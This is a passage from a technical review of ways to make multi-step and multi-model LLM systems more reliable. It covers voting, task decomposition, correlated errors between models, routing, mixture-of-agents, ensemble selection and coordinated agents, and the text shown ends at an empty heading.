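The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the strategy. The complete state of the puzzle fits into a few lines, so no information is lost between calls, and correct replies are identical. The error rate was fairly even across steps and didn't rise noticeably with more disks. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle outright, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan.

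MAKER has no rule-based check that a move is correct. It relies on random redundancy, as *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes, so the correct answer has to be the most common one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests a similar system on a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces swap sides on a one-dimensional board in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and used one call per move. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle. The voting column uses MAKER's rule with a lead of three, and the last column uses Pushkin and Abbé's own method.

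| Pieces per side | Moves | One reply per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

MAKER completed a million moves with voting, but here voting failed at 195. The model almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If a step fails 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three gets it right only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply. Raising the required lead to ten lowers the voting success rate to 1.7%.

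o4-mini had difficulty updating the board rather than choosing the move. When a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, it often left one out and wrote a board that was too short. MAKER discards suspicious replies, but Pushkin and Abbé left this step out of their comparison and doubt that it would catch systematic errors. But a format check that counted the pieces, as MAKER's counts disks, would reject a board with one missing. The correct replies might then win the vote, so these results are better evidence against voting without any check than against the full MAKER method, which might do better on this puzzle.

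LEAD first samples several predictions of the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the current move. On GPT-5.2's hardest move in a 15-piece puzzle, the model was right half the time when a call began at that move, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier. How hard a step is therefore depends partly on where the task is divided.

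The method uses about 7 million tokens per solution with 13 pieces, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary step voting. It identifies hard steps by disagreement among samples, so it misses steps on which every sample makes the same mistake. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2's samples agreed on wrong moves so often that the researchers had to raise the number of initial samples from 17 to 70.

### Who divides the task

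In tasks other than puzzles, a person or program has to decide how to divide the work, and voting on the individual parts can't correct a bad division. If the division is wrong 10% of the time, the 97% success rate in the 100-step example falls to 87%.

Early methods let the model decide how to divide the task. In least-to-most prompting (Zhou et al., 2022), the model breaks a problem into simpler ones, then solves them in order. Decomposed prompting (Khot et al., 2022) sends each kind of sub-task to its own prompt or to ordinary software. Both methods were meant to solve problems too hard to solve in one go, not to make failures independent. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that a model may leave out necessary sub-tasks or add irrelevant ones when it divides a task. It describes a common compromise in which a person writes the outline and the model fills in the details.

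A poor prompt can make a model worse at deciding whether to divide a problem. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (2026) prints the prompts its system uses. The decision prompt includes only the first 200 characters of the problem description, so the model can miss a later requirement. It recommends division when the sub-tasks are independent, but the next prompt asks for interdependent sub-problems.

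How a task is divided can matter a lot. Jwalapuram and colleagues, cited by Anchan and Sen, tested models on processing several investors' transactions scattered through long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it voted over repeated attempts at the whole task and 96.5 with a division designed by experts, which cost only 16% more. Frameworks that automatically organised the work gained at most 6.6 points. The expert division barely helped GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen's explanation is that splitting can't help a model that already fails on the small parts.

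Several methods try to find better divisions without an expert:

- Meyerson and colleagues tested a version of MAKER that divides multiplication problems itself. The model proposes several ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the answers, further calls vote for one proposal, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.
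- *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) rewrites the task as a set of constraints and uses a formal measure of complexity to decide where to cut. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, this beat Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model searches over its own intermediate steps, by 3 to 8 points.
- *SCOPE* (2026), which builds classification rules out of smaller questions, revises the division after seeing where it fails on labelled examples. Before recommending a change, the model has to check similar examples that the current rule gets right, to avoid breaking them.

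Voting between proposed ways to divide a task can fail when the proposals share an error, just as voting between answers can. If the model usually overlooks the same requirement, most proposals will leave it out. SCOPE's labelled examples can expose this omission because they don't come from the model.

### Solving the task by several divisions

Suppose an accountant's system has to total a company's payments and can divide them by month or by account. Dividing by month might miss a payment that one month's file lists as pending and the next leaves out as already recorded. Dividing by account could count transfers between two accounts twice. If the system divided by month three times, it would miss the same payment each time, and a vote would select the wrong total. Using each method once would produce two different totals, so the accountant would know that something was wrong but not which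 total to trust. Both methods would still share an error if the original records were incomplete.

In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) divide programming problems in several ways. They train one copy of a model to split a problem into up to six functions, each with a written specification, and another copy to write the functions separately. With $k$ versions of each of $n$ functions, software can assemble and test up to $k^n$ programs from only $nk+1$ model calls.

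Suppose a program needs four functions, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. If it writes the whole program in one go, it succeeds 0.16% of the time, and 33 attempts have a 5% chance of including a correct program. If it instead writes eight versions of each function, it has a 48% chance of getting at least one correct version of each. The 4,096 possible combinations of these versions are far from independent, since they all fail if every version of any one function is wrong.

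Versions of a function written under the same plan all fail if the plan is bad. If half of all plans are sound, writing 32 versions of each function under one plan succeeds 50% of the time. Writing eight versions of each function under each of four plans uses the same number of function calls and succeeds 67% of the time.

The next table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after DecompRL training and after ordinary reinforcement learning on whole programs.

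| Tokens per problem | Whole programs | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

Splitting the task does worse on a small budget, because functions written separately fit together less reliably. On the largest budget, DecompRL solved only about six more of the 279 problems than the best competing method, which reached 46%. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of trying several plans from the benefit of recombining functions.

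*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) varies how the model reads a question instead of how it divides the work. One model writes three interpretations of the question, answers each and takes a vote. This improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions and often beat a vote between different models. The result suggests that varying the interpretation can make some of one model's attempts fail differently, but short questions are weak evidence about long tasks.

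### What gets lost between the parts

Each boundary between parts is another place where the task can fail. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which each sub-problem is handled by a call that receives only that sub-problem's description. This keeps prompts short, but the description has to contain everything the call needs. If the description gives an amount in cents but omits the unit, three calls voting on the answer may all treat the amount as dollars.

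Passing on the whole history avoids such omissions, but it also passes any mistakes to every later part. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Sinha and colleagues in which errors already in the context made further errors more likely. The length of a context alone can also lower accuracy. An engineer therefore has to weigh the drawbacks of a growing context against the information lost at each handoff.

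Anchan and Sen turn this trade-off into a formula. They measure losses by the negative logarithm of the success probability, so that losses add up over the steps. Let the loss per step grow by $\lambda$ for each token of context, let each step add $a$ tokens, and let each handoff cause a loss $h$ and pass on a summary of $r$ tokens. A new agent for every step beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

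$$\frac{2(h+\lambda r)}{\lambda a}$$

In their example, an agent checks a ledger in which each transaction adds $a=400$ tokens. With a 300-token summary, $\lambda=0.000005$ and $h=0.02$, the formula gives 21.5, so splitting helps when there are at least 22 transactions. For a long ledger, the best block size is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda a)}$, or four to five transactions per agent. MAKER can use single steps because it passes on the complete state and loses almost nothing.

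They then measured both losses for gpt-oss-20b on real runs of such a ledger task and predicted that splitting the task into five-step blocks would beat using a single agent on ledgers of ten or more transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the three lengths they tested. They didn't test the prediction that a single agent does better on short ledgers.

Formatting errors can also stop one part's output from being used by the next. In another of their experiments, gpt-oss-20b solved short arithmetic problems after a long stretch of irrelevant text. With about 63,000 tokens in the context, it left out the required answer line in 51 of 200 replies, although 47 of those 51 gave the right number. A program that relied on that line would have rejected all 51. The malformed replies were wrong 8% of the time and the well-formed ones 5%, so bad formatting was a much weaker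 sign of error here than MAKER's design assumes. An engineer who wants to discard malformed replies should first measure how often they are wrong.

Voting within a step can't recover information lost in a handoff, because all the voters start from the same incomplete summary. In the 100-step example with independent errors, if one handoff in a thousand drops something a later step needs, the success rate falls from 97% to 88%.

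## Using different models

When the methods described so far use a single model, every attempt lacks whatever that model never learned. A second model was trained separately, so it may have learned facts that the first didn't, or may interpret an unclear task differently. It helps less the more the two models' errors overlap, and even models from competing companies share many errors.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

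Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap, mostly using the models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose at random |
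|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure differs from the error correlation ρ, which is based on how often both models are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Which wrong answers the models give matters when the final answer is chosen by vote, but not when a checker is used. If one of three models is right and the other two give different wrong answers, the vote is a three-way tie, but if they give the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

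More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, the researchers' regression gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above that average. A shared company adds 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared base architecture adds 8. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models, using a measure that accounts for the models' probabilities.

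Stronger models get most easy questions right, so the errors they still share may come mainly from questions with one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Shared errors therefore don't necessarily mean that stronger models reason more alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used general-knowledge test. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or the question had more than one correct option. Such cases are rare, but when nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, an evaluator should check the answer key first.

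Overlap also matters to people judged by several models. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each use a model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is legitimate, because the models may agree that someone doesn't fit the job, but using different models didn't give applicants 20 independent chances.

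### Forecasts and rough estimates

Averaging forecasts from several models removes less error than it would if the models' errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, so averaging the three reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent models would. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove this bias.

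The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models make the same mistakes, because each error also depends on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose three perfect forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Their errors are all −0.5 if it lands heads and +0.5 if it lands tails, so the errors have a correlation of 1 even though no forecaster made a mistake. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way. Unpredictable outcomes can't explain all of the models' error, though, since the combined forecasts of Metaculus users had about half the average squared error of the best model.

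Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated shared error from random error more directly. They used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer that is 100 times too high has an error of 2, and split the error of answer $k$ to problem $j$ into three parts:

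$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the additional error shared by all its answers to problem $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the random error in one answer. Averaging shrinks only the random error, so averaging the repair-time estimates would not correct for the two days of testing they all left out.

For the typical model, $c_j$ accounted for 91% of the variance in its errors. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each problem. The random parts of the errors were almost uncorrelated, so the attempts were independent given the task, but those parts were too small for averaging to help much.

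Answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 at a correlation of 0.91. Combining answers from five similarly accurate models gave an error 6.6% lower than the average error when each model's repeated answers were combined separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Mixing in another model slightly reduced the shared error but usually added more error than it removed. Most of the models were small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

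### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that returns one of its models' answers can't be right on a question that they all get wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most $1-\beta$, whether it picks an answer by vote, by judge or by checker. The most it can gain over its best single model is

$$P(\text{best model wrong})-\beta$$

In June 2026, Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, which gives a β of 5.2%. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect selector would have reached 94.8%, 11.2 points more.

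Pairwise correlations can't determine β when there are more than two models. In Chen's data, a Gaussian copula fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of problems, but the observed rate is about 2.5 times as high. Giving every pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap grows with the number of models, as the common-shock model predicts. The correlation used in the copula must be the one between the normally distributed variables assumed to underlie the right-or-wrong results (0.78 here), not the one between the results themselves (0.53). An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the second, which lowers the prediction to 0.16% and makes the gap look 32-fold.

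The next table shows how few questions these results rest on. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Hardest level of the MATH problems | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3% to 7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |
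| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its MATH-500 result is somewhat suspect. The best score, 83.6%, is low for 2026, since reasoning models had passed 95% on this benchmark by early 2025. Chen left out dedicated reasoning versions, which may explain part of the gap. The grader could also have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, which would make every model that uses that form fail on the same problems. The programming result is less likely to have this problem because Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader, but it is based on only five joint failures.

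The two GPQA results come from the same set of questions. In the free-response version, Chen removed the options and had a panel of five models judge the answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% for the 11 models that took both versions, and there were some questions that no model answered correctly. Such questions are very unlikely with four options, because at least one model will almost always guess correctly. If 52 models all guessed at random, they would all miss a given question about once in three million times. Even 18 models guessing at random would all miss only 0.6% of questions, so the smaller number of models in the free-response test probably isn't the main reason the results differ. However, β depends on how many judges must accept an answer for it to count as correct. It is 24.1% if all of them must, and 3.8% if one is enough.

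High coverage on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that different models have different knowledge. The best model scored 84.6% on multiple-choice GPQA, and for every question, at least one model was right. Some of the apparent 15.4-point gain from combining models comes from lucky guesses, which no selector could recognise.

By measuring β first, an engineer can avoid building a selector that isn't worth its cost. On MATH-500, the lower end of the interval for β is 3.0%, so even the best possible selector is unlikely to gain more than 13.4 points. If that gain wouldn't justify the cost of running several models, the engineer has no reason to build the selector.

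### Sending each question to one model

A router picks a model for each question in advance, so only one model answers it. Chen tested four routers on 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks, with 15 models to choose from. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, was right on 92.3% of the questions, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. The table gives the share of this 4.4-point gain that each router achieved. A negative figure means the router did worse than always using the best model.

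| Router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model of the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Stronger model that predicts whether each candidate will be right | −9% |
| Classifier trained to name the best candidate | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a description of each candidate's strengths | 0% |

GPT-5-mini chose the best overall model for every question. Chen concludes that the text of a question is little help in predicting which model will be right when leading models disagree. The evidence is weak, because the best model was wrong and another was right on only about 21 of the 480 questions. The first router's uncertainty interval runs from −67% to 50%. Chen did not train a router for the 67-model set, where the possible gain was larger.

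A cascade instead chooses the model after seeing some answers. A cheap model goes first, and a stronger one takes over when the cheap model's output seems uncertain. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. On questions not used to set the threshold, this was 11 points more accurate than choosing randomly between the two models at the same cost. Disagreement among the answers helped identify hard questions, whereas the routers had to predict difficulty from the wording. A cascade mainly lowers the cost of reaching a given accuracy, and it can't detect errors that the cheap model makes in all five answers.

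Businesses already spread their work across many models, and Chen says they do this for cost, speed and reliability. The accuracy gains and losses reported here were measured on benchmarks. In commercial services, the mix of questions and the consequences of a wrong answer may be very different.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Long written answers are hard to put to a vote, so some systems have another model combine several drafts into one response. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known system of this kind. Six open models each write a draft. Each model then receives the question and all six drafts and writes a new response. After one or two such rounds, a final model writes the answer. The prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be biased or incorrect.

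On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses with those of a reference model, the system won 65.1% of comparisons, while GPT-4o won 57.5%. Wang and colleagues attributed part of this result to the diversity of the models. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with drafts from six different models and 56.7% with six drafts from one model.

The choice of that one model mattered more than the mixing. It appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B, and in another of their results, using drafts from WizardLM instead scored 63.8%, which is higher than the mixture's score. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method based on this called Self-MoA, which takes every draft from the best available model. In their test, combining six drafts from WizardLM scored 65.7%, while the six-model mixture scored 59.1%. WizardLM scored 53.1% on its own and the weakest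 of the six models scored 25.4%, so mixing replaced good drafts with much poorer ones.

Li and colleagues then tested more than 70 combinations of draft quality and diversity on each of three benchmarks. Both helped, but quality helped more. On mathematics, raising the drafts' average accuracy by one standard deviation improved the final score by about 4.7 points, while raising diversity by one standard deviation improved it by 2.8. They measured diversity from the drafts' text, so drafts that make the same errors in different words can count as diverse.

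The result is less clear when the models are about equally good. Li and colleagues tested two models with almost the same accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and used Qwen2 7B to combine the drafts each time.

| Source of the six drafts | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B (66.2% on its own) | 69.0% |
| Three from each model | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (66.4% on its own) | 71.3% |

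The mixture beat the 70.1% average of the two single-model versions but did not beat the better one. The two models' own scores were nearly the same, so an engineer could hardly have known beforehand which one to repeat, and the mixture was the safer choice. In a further test, the researchers added drafts from another model to 30 drafts from Qwen2. Llama's drafts raised accuracy by about 2%, while drafts from a model about five points weaker than Qwen2 lowered it by more than 1.5%.

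Chen found a clearer advantage from mixing models when they were newer and similar in quality. The test used six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and compared three different models with three samples from the best single one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. The mixture was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and its lead ranged from 1 to 5 points across all 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On MATH-500, the mixture led by 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

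When models differ in quality, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. Chen let every trio of the 15 models vote on each question. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on the easier benchmarks. This can happen even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose three such models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. The majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one. If the weaker models were each 85% accurate, the majority would be right 95.2% of the time.

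A reliable checker removes this danger. If errors are again independent, at least one of the three models with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% is right 99.1% of the time. An engineer with good tests can therefore use a weaker model that fails on different tasks, even if it would make a vote less accurate.

### Choosing the members

Choosing models for an ensemble involves a tradeoff, because the most accurate ones can be near-copies of each other and the most different ones can be weak. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) balances accuracy and difference using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

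The method needs a set of yes-or-no questions with known answers. It first chooses the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answers. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining model contributes the most further information, until the budget is used up. To answer a new question, it finds the known questions on which the chosen models gave exactly the same pattern of yeses and noes, and returns the most common correct answer among them.

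If errors are equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, the information that model $j$ adds to a chosen set $S$ is

$$I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $X$ stands for the models' answers, and $E$ records whether each answer is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a model for giving the same answers as the others. The third term corrects this penalty, which would otherwise be too harsh because accurate models agree mostly by being right.

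Suppose the first model chosen is right 83% of the time. One candidate for the second is right 82% of the time, but both models are wrong on 11% of questions, compared with the 3% expected if their errors were independent. Another candidate is right only 66% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first model's.

| Candidate | Accuracy term | Penalty for agreement | Correction for errors | Information added |
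|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with overlapping errors | 0.320 | −0.443 | +0.174 | 0.052 bits |
| Weak, with independent errors | 0.075 | −0.032 | 0 | 0.043 bits |

The full formula slightly favours the strong candidate, while the first two terms alone would favour the weak one. Turkmen and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 models on medical exam questions. Their method started with GPT-5-chat and added GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the correction, it next chose Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which answered only 66% and 67% of questions correctly.

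The full method reduced errors only slightly. The five models it chose had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so adding four models lowered it by only about 0.6 percentage points. On MMLU, the best ensemble had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with about 15% for the best single model.

Larger ensembles did worse, and with all 13 models the error rate on MMLU rose to about 17%. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 labelled questions to learn what each pattern meant from. A simple majority vote avoids that problem but ignores which models tend to be wrong together.

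Even with unlimited labelled data, a larger ensemble stops improving at some point. Turkmen and colleagues prove this for models with equal accuracy $\alpha$ above one half whose errors follow the single-factor Gaussian copula with correlation $\rho$. With infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate is still

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

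where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the limits are:

| Correlation in the copula | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

The medical questions had an average correlation of 0.55. The remaining errors come from questions that more than half of the models get wrong. Under the copula, a checker could still find the right answer to most of these questions, but Chen's 17 unsolved problems suggest that no real model gets some questions right. Turkmen and colleagues found that the copula fitted their data well, including how often many models failed at once. Both findings can be right, because Turkmen and colleagues used 12 models and yes-or-no questions, while the underestimate Chen reported grew with the number of models and appeared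 on open-ended tasks.

### What models from different companies share

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a widespread misconception or a gap in that text can affect all the models. Spiro names this as a possible cause of the correlated forecasts, along with similar training on human feedback and similar network designs, but didn't test any of the three. One result fits the idea that models pick up human biases from text. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the models mostly leaned too far towards "yes" on the same topics as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure comes from only five topics, and on later questions the correlation was −0.28.

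Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, can copy errors more directly. Buyers may not know that a model was distilled. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong (99.87%). The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Distillation could explain the match, but so could a shared underlying model or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

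Wrong answer keys in benchmarks can cause different models to share errors for reasons unrelated to their training, though how much they matter varies. Faulty questions explain most of the errors that nearly all models made in Bradley's study, but not the shared errors on Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their problems as possibly having a wrong answer, and removing these changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

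The company that made a model is an unreliable guide to which errors it shares with other models. Turkmen and colleagues found error correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 among OpenAI's models on the medical questions and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies. Chen found a much smaller difference on MMLU-Pro, with correlations of 0.40 within companies and 0.38 between them, and Fortuna and Bertalanič detected no such difference between families of open models. Closely related models can also differ. In Bradley's comparison, Llama 3 70B Instruct shared fewer wrong answers with the other models than any of them did, but its base model and direct successor showed no such difference. To find a second model that fails on different tasks, an engineer therefore has to run the candidates on the intended tasks and compare their errors.

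## Running separate agents

An engineer with only one good enough model can still vary everything around it by running several agents, each with its own context, tools, workspace and sequence of decisions. Small differences between runs can grow, as in the earlier example of the two database queries, and a long run has many steps at which differences can arise. If two runs have a 3% chance of diverging at each step, there is a 78% chance that they will have diverged after 50 steps.

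Two isolated agents with the same model, prompt and tools can take different paths and still fail in the same way. Running both is equivalent to retrying one long attempt. To change their chance of failing on a given task, an engineer has to give them different tools, starting points or strategies.

### What agents with the same model share

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 coding agents on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Two agents that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in different frameworks solved 78.3% and 79.2% of the tasks and had the same outcome on 93%. This implies that both failed on about 18% of tasks, compared with 4.5% if their failures were independent. Their error correlation was about 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 that Chen measured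 between repeated answers from one model. Together they would solve about 82% of the tasks, only three points more than the better agent alone.

Agents with the same framework but different models agreed less, on 47% to 88% of tasks. Part of that difference comes from pairing strong models with weak ones, which disagree whenever only the strong one succeeds.

All 19 agents failed on 55 tasks, 12 of which required changing at most ten lines in a single file. One of the 12 involved the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens. When a user saved and reloaded a figure, the library stored the doubled value and then doubled it again. The correct repair restores the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but edited four other files to prevent the doubling on screen. Mehtiyev and Assunção trace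 ten of the 12 failures to similar misjudgements, in which the agent repairs the wrong part of the program or gets the scope of the repair wrong.

The agents also kept the same working habits whatever the size of the repair. Of the six agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, one started editing immediately, while another consistently made its first edit at about the tenth step. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on testing and weak ones 12% to 19%, on small and large repairs alike. Each agent ran only once per task, so the study can't show how much repeated runs of one agent differ. But it gives little reason to expect an agent to change its way of working because a task is hard, so an engineer who wants a different strategy has to assign it.

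General instructions may not be enough to make agents behave differently. The OpenHands framework's prompt is 16 times as long as SWE-agent's and prescribes an eight-phase workflow. With Claude 4 Sonnet, agents in the two frameworks still did about the same amount of testing and solved 70.4% and 66.6% of the tasks. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap in solve rates was 19 points, so a framework's instructions seem to matter less as models improve.

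### Redirecting agents whose plans overlap

An engineer can assign each agent a more specific strategy. For a software bug, the engineer might tell one agent to reproduce the fault first, another to trace the data backwards from the faulty output, and a third to compare the code with an earlier version that worked. But the engineer has to choose these strategies before seeing any of the work, and the agents may still converge on the same plan.

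*ExComm* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the strategies during the run. Each of four agents keeps a list of the facts it has found and a list of planned actions. After each round of work, the system takes these steps:

1. A coordinator compares the agents' facts and looks for claims that can't all be true.
2. It investigates each conflict with its own tools, such as web search or a program that runs code.
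3. It sends the result only to the agents involved. They add it next to their original claim instead of replacing the claim, because the coordinator may be wrong.
4. It reads all four plans, looking for overlaps and for promising routes that no agent is taking. It can then order an agent to change its plan, with at most one order per agent in each round.

Suppose four agents have to find out how many people a company employed in 2019. Three plan to search news articles, and the fourth plans to read the annual report. The coordinator could tell one of the three to look for a regulatory filing instead. If one agent then records 4,000 employees and another records 6,000, the coordinator checks the figure and tells only those two agents the result. No agent sees another's full notes, because it might then copy the other's approach.

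The researchers tested the system on competition mathematics (AIME) and on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. The table shows average accuracy. When several agents ran, a majority vote decided the answer.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.1% | 49.2% |
| Four isolated agents | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| Four isolated agents that review their own work | 39.4% | 57.3% |
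| Four agents with the coordinator | 46.2% | 62.3% |

Four coordinated Gemini agents did slightly better than eight isolated ones, which reached 44.7%. The coordinated agents also cost less in a test on the 2024 AIME problems. Larger models can benefit too. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters improved from 59.1% with isolated agents to 63.0% with coordinated ones.

To find out which part of the system helped, the researchers added the parts one at a time.

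| Version, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | AIME 2024 | Hardest level of GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| Coordinator's findings replace the agents' facts | 68.3% | 8.0% |
| Findings added next to the agents' facts | 71.4% | 9.3% |
| Redirection of overlapping plans as well | 72.5% | 14.8% |

On AIME, most of the gain came from settling factual conflicts. Redirecting plans added 1.1 points, or about a third of a problem in each 30-problem run. On the hardest GAIA questions, nearly all the gain came from redirecting plans, perhaps because there are many more ways to approach an open-ended search than a mathematics problem.

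Comparing the agents' facts can reveal an error only if the agents disagree. Other models checked the agents' work, and 67% to 72% of the errors they found, depending on the benchmark, contradicted another agent's beliefs. Another agent shared the false belief in 6% of errors on AIME and 14% on GAIA. For the remaining errors, no other agent had a belief on the matter. The coordinator may still catch some errors by reviewing a single agent's facts.

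### Explorers, optimizers and evolving populations

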